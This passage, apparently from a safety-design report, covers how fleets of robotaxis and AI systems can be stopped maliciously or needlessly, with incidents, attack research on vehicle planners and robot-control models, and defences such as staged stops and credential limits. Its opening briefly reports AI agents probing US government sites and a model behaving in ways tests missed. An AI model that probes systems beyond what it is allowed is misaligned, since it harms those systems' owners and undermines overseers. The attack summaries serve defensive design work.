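OpenAI would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system again for weaknesses. It decided not to resume training the model involved at all. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI had already restarted one model in stages. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, staff turned those failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave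 users more control.

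## Limiting what a malicious stop can achieve

In 2023, anyone with a traffic cone could stop a robotaxi in San Francisco, whereas the US government needed a legal order to halt Fable 5. A cautious system stops when it detects signs of danger, so an outsider can stop it just by creating those signs. The outsider doesn't need to damage the system or break into it, because the stop itself causes the harm.

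Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, expected this weakness to be common in commercial driverless cars because one fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or put it out of business. They suggested that an attacker might want to harm a competitor, make money or make a political point, and could choose to stop a car outside a fire station.

Ordinary drivers already take advantage of the same caution. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of passengers' experiences, one participant said other cars cut in because the robotaxi wouldn't compete for its lane.

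### Three incidents on real streets

| Incident | Who acted | Vehicles affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, September 2022 | Hackers; the group Anonymous claimed responsibility | Several dozen taxis with human drivers | About 40 minutes |
| San Francisco, July 2023 | Safe Street Rebel, an activist group | Two robotaxis in one evening's protest | Perhaps 10 minutes each |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | Riley Walz, a software engineer, and about 50 people | Dozens of Waymos | About 10 minutes |

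Hackers used the Yandex Taxi app to send drivers to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road in Moscow, and traffic there came to a standstill, according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit*. Yandex confirmed the bulk orders and said it had fixed the flaw, Newsweek reported.

Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services, published a video showing that a cone on the bonnet disabled a car (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Mission Local followed the group one evening, when it took 45 minutes to stop one Waymo and one Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street. The activists estimated that a company crew could arrive in ten minutes. The cars stayed put until a technician reset them, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Neither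 company told KQED why a cone had this effect.

Everyone in Walz's group ordered a Waymo to the city's longest dead-end street at the same time. The cars lined up bumper to bumper on a narrow road near Coit Tower, according to Hoodline (2025). Nobody got in, and KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reports that the cars waited about ten minutes. SFist (2025) reports that Waymo charged each person $5 for not showing up, so the prank cost about $250.

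The Moscow hackers and Walz's group gathered vehicles in one place, where the vehicles blocked each other. Neither group sent a stop command, so safeguards on the stop function alone would not have prevented either incident.

In both San Francisco cases, each participant tied up roughly one car for about ten minutes. Stopping 100 cars that way would take roughly 100 people. The Moscow hackers used a software flaw, so sending another dozen taxis may have taken little extra effort. Designers should therefore start with the commands that can affect many vehicles at once.

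### Experiments on needless stopping

Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. A planner is the software that decides when a car should go, stop or change lanes. They found nine flaws that ordinary objects or road users could trigger without blocking the car's path. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

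Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from excessive caution, such as an oversized safety margin. These are harder to fix because a smaller margin might let the car hit something. Wan and colleagues suggested margins that shrink at low speed but did not develop the idea.

The researchers demonstrated the flaws in simulation and on data recorded from a human-driven car. The planners followed hand-written rules, whereas many newer ones learn from examples, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current robotaxi would stop.

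More recent experiments have mostly tried to mislead a car's perception:

- Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, made a real test vehicle running Autoware brake for obstacles that did not exist. They did this without access to its software.
- Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, changed the appearance of another vehicle in recorded driving scenes. At best, this caused needless hard braking in 87.5 per cent of cases.
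- Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, altered the look of the road surface in recorded scenes. They report a "false-stop rate" of 33 per cent for a simple planner, but this also counts large sideways deviations, so the share of actual stops may be lower.

Wang and colleagues also tried their altered scenes on a planner that learns the whole task from camera image to path. Its path moved by only about half a metre on average. This may mean newer planners are harder to stop, but the team had not designed the scenes to mislead this one.

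Robots have a similar weakness. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used altered images to make three robot-control models stop acting, with an average success rate of 76.2 per cent. A frozen robot can look as though it is on standby or has finished its task, which may delay help.

None of these experiments involved a commercial robotaxi service, and several assume the attacker has detailed knowledge of the perception model. They show that needless stops are possible in current research systems, but they do not measure how often such stops happen to cars on the road.

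### Checking before a long stop

If a car needs two different sensors to agree before it brakes, an attacker has to fool both, but the car is also more likely to miss a necessary stop. Yahia and colleagues discuss adding thermal cameras or combining several sensors, but acknowledge that these defences also have limits.

Software that looks for signs of tampering can also fail. In the road-surface experiment, two AI models acting as judges accepted 80 to 84 per cent of the altered images as realistic. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector that worked well in simulation, but only against attackers who did not know about it. The paper suggests switching to a backup "safe mode" when the detector finds an attack, but if that mode simply stops the car, an attacker who wanted to stop it still succeeds.

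A safer design lets one sensor trigger the braking and requires confirmation only before a long stop. The car then brakes without delay in a real emergency, and another sensor or a remote worker can release it within seconds if the alarm is false. An attacker can still cause a brief stop, which may be enough to cause a rear-end crash on a fast road.

The human check has its own risks. A worker who has seen 50 hoaxes may wrongly dismiss a real hazard, so a released car should move off slowly and keep its normal braking. Remote help can also make things worse. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near cones that were not blocking the road. It called for remote help twice, which aggravated the problem, and a roadside team had to come. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have.

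### A better resting place and quicker clearance

Suppose an intruder orders 1,000 cars to stop. If every car stops in its lane, the intruder blocks 1,000 lanes. If 950 can first reach a parking space or a clear stretch of kerb, the intruder blocks only 50 lanes. Passengers still lose their rides, but far fewer ambulances get stuck.

If parking takes each car 30 seconds, a fleet with dangerously faulty steering would keep driving in traffic for those 30 seconds. Operators therefore need a separate order for an immediate stop, with tighter control over who can use it.

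Moving to a better stopping place helps less when someone stops a robotaxi with a traffic cone. People are standing around the car, and it can't reliably detect whether anyone is touching it, so it should stay where it is. Restarting the car sooner would help more. If a passer-by could remove the cone and a remote worker could then check the cameras and restart the car, a ten-minute obstruction might last two minutes. Protesters could put the cone back, but they would have to stay with the car to do so. The worker might restart a damaged car or miss someone beside a wheel, so any sign of a collision should still require an inspection.

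### Limiting how many vehicles one person can affect

After Walz's prank, Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*. De Boer reports in *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack* that the restriction covered a two-block radius. This kept more cars from arriving and let service continue in the rest of the city, but the prank still left everyone in those blocks without rides overnight.

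Limiting how many cars can head for the same street would reduce the disruption a malicious stop could cause. If a dead end has room for five cars to turn round, the company could send five and offer everyone else a pick-up point on a through road. Walz compared his prank to the end of a big concert, according to Futurism's *End of the Road*. The limit would help after a concert too, because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. In a wildfire, however, it could leave people waiting at the end of a road they need to escape from. Staff should be able to raise the limit at once, and people who can't walk to the pick-up point should get the first cars.

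Hong presents the prank as a cybersecurity problem and points to California's requirement that companies follow federal cybersecurity guidance. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers in many countries to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity. These rules matter for stolen passwords and forged commands, but Walz's group used the app as ordinary customers do, so a company also has to consider what people can do with its normal functions.

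Stop orders need limits as well. A company could divide 1,000 cars into ten groups and give each group its own credentials, so that one stolen password can stop only 100 cars. The accounts that police use to override cars or close areas to them need the same limits. The limit has to count all recent orders together, or an intruder could stop the whole fleet with ten smaller orders. It also has to run outside the server that sends the orders, since someone who controls that server could otherwise switch the limit off.

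In a real emergency, separate credentials slow the company down. If one manager has to phone ten people and each call takes a minute, the last group gets its order ten minutes late.

### Halting 1,000 cars in ten batches

A *staged stop* halts a fleet in batches, which gives staff time to cancel a false order. Suppose a company halts its 1,000 cars in batches of 100, one minute apart, starting immediately. The number of cars a malicious order stops then depends on how quickly someone cancels it.

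| Time until cancellation | Cars stopped | Cars still running |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 | 900 |
| 3.5 minutes | 400 | 600 |
| 6.5 minutes | 700 | 300 |
| More than 9 minutes | 1,000 | 0 |

If nobody is watching, staging the stop only delays the same result by nine minutes. The first batch should also be spread across the city, because 100 cars stopping in one district could block it completely.

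Now suppose that the order is genuine, because a software fault has made the cars dangerous. The second batch drives for one extra minute, the third for two and the last for nine. The total is

100 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 4,500 vehicle-minutes

or 75 hours of driving with the fault. If the fault causes a serious crash every 1,000 hours, the delay adds 0.075 crashes on average. If it causes one every 10 hours, the delay adds 7.5.

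Staging is worthwhile if the needless stops it prevents would do more harm than those 75 hours of faulty driving. If staff usually cancel a false order after 3.5 minutes, staging prevents 600 stops. With equal numbers of false and genuine orders, it reduces total harm only if an hour of faulty driving does less than eight times as much harm as one needless stop (600 ÷ 75 = 8). If false orders are ten times as common as genuine ones, the limit rises to 80 times.

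Asking a second person to approve the order can add less driving time. If approval takes 30 seconds and all 1,000 cars then stop together, they drive for an extra 500 vehicle-minutes, or about 8 hours. If the second person recognises a false order, no cars stop. But a genuine stop would never happen if that person were asleep or the phone network were down.

The two methods work better together. The company asks for approval first, and if nobody answers within 30 seconds, it starts stopping the cars in batches. Approval at any point stops all the remaining cars at once. An intruder with one stolen account could still stop some cars, but staff would have time to limit the number. A genuine order would still stop every car if nobody answered, though the delay would allow up to 83 hours of faulty driving.

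That is still too slow for a fault that could kill someone within minutes. For such faults, the company needs a stop order that two people on duty can give together and that takes effect immediately, and it should run drills to measure how long they take. Cancelling an order should be at least as hard as giving one, because otherwise an intruder could cancel a genuine stop and leave dangerous cars on the road.

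### Carrying on when the link fails

An attacker who can't send a stop order may still be able to cut the connection between the cars and the company. If every car stops when it loses that connection, sending stop orders in batches or requiring approval for them doesn't help. If the cars can park themselves without it, the attack still cancels rides but blocks far fewer streets.

But a car without a link can't receive a genuine stop order either. One compromise is to let it drive for up to five minutes while it looks for somewhere to park. If a dangerous fault appeared just as the link failed, 1,000 cars could together drive for another 83 hours before stopping. A car that detects a serious fault in itself should therefore stop sooner, without waiting for an order.
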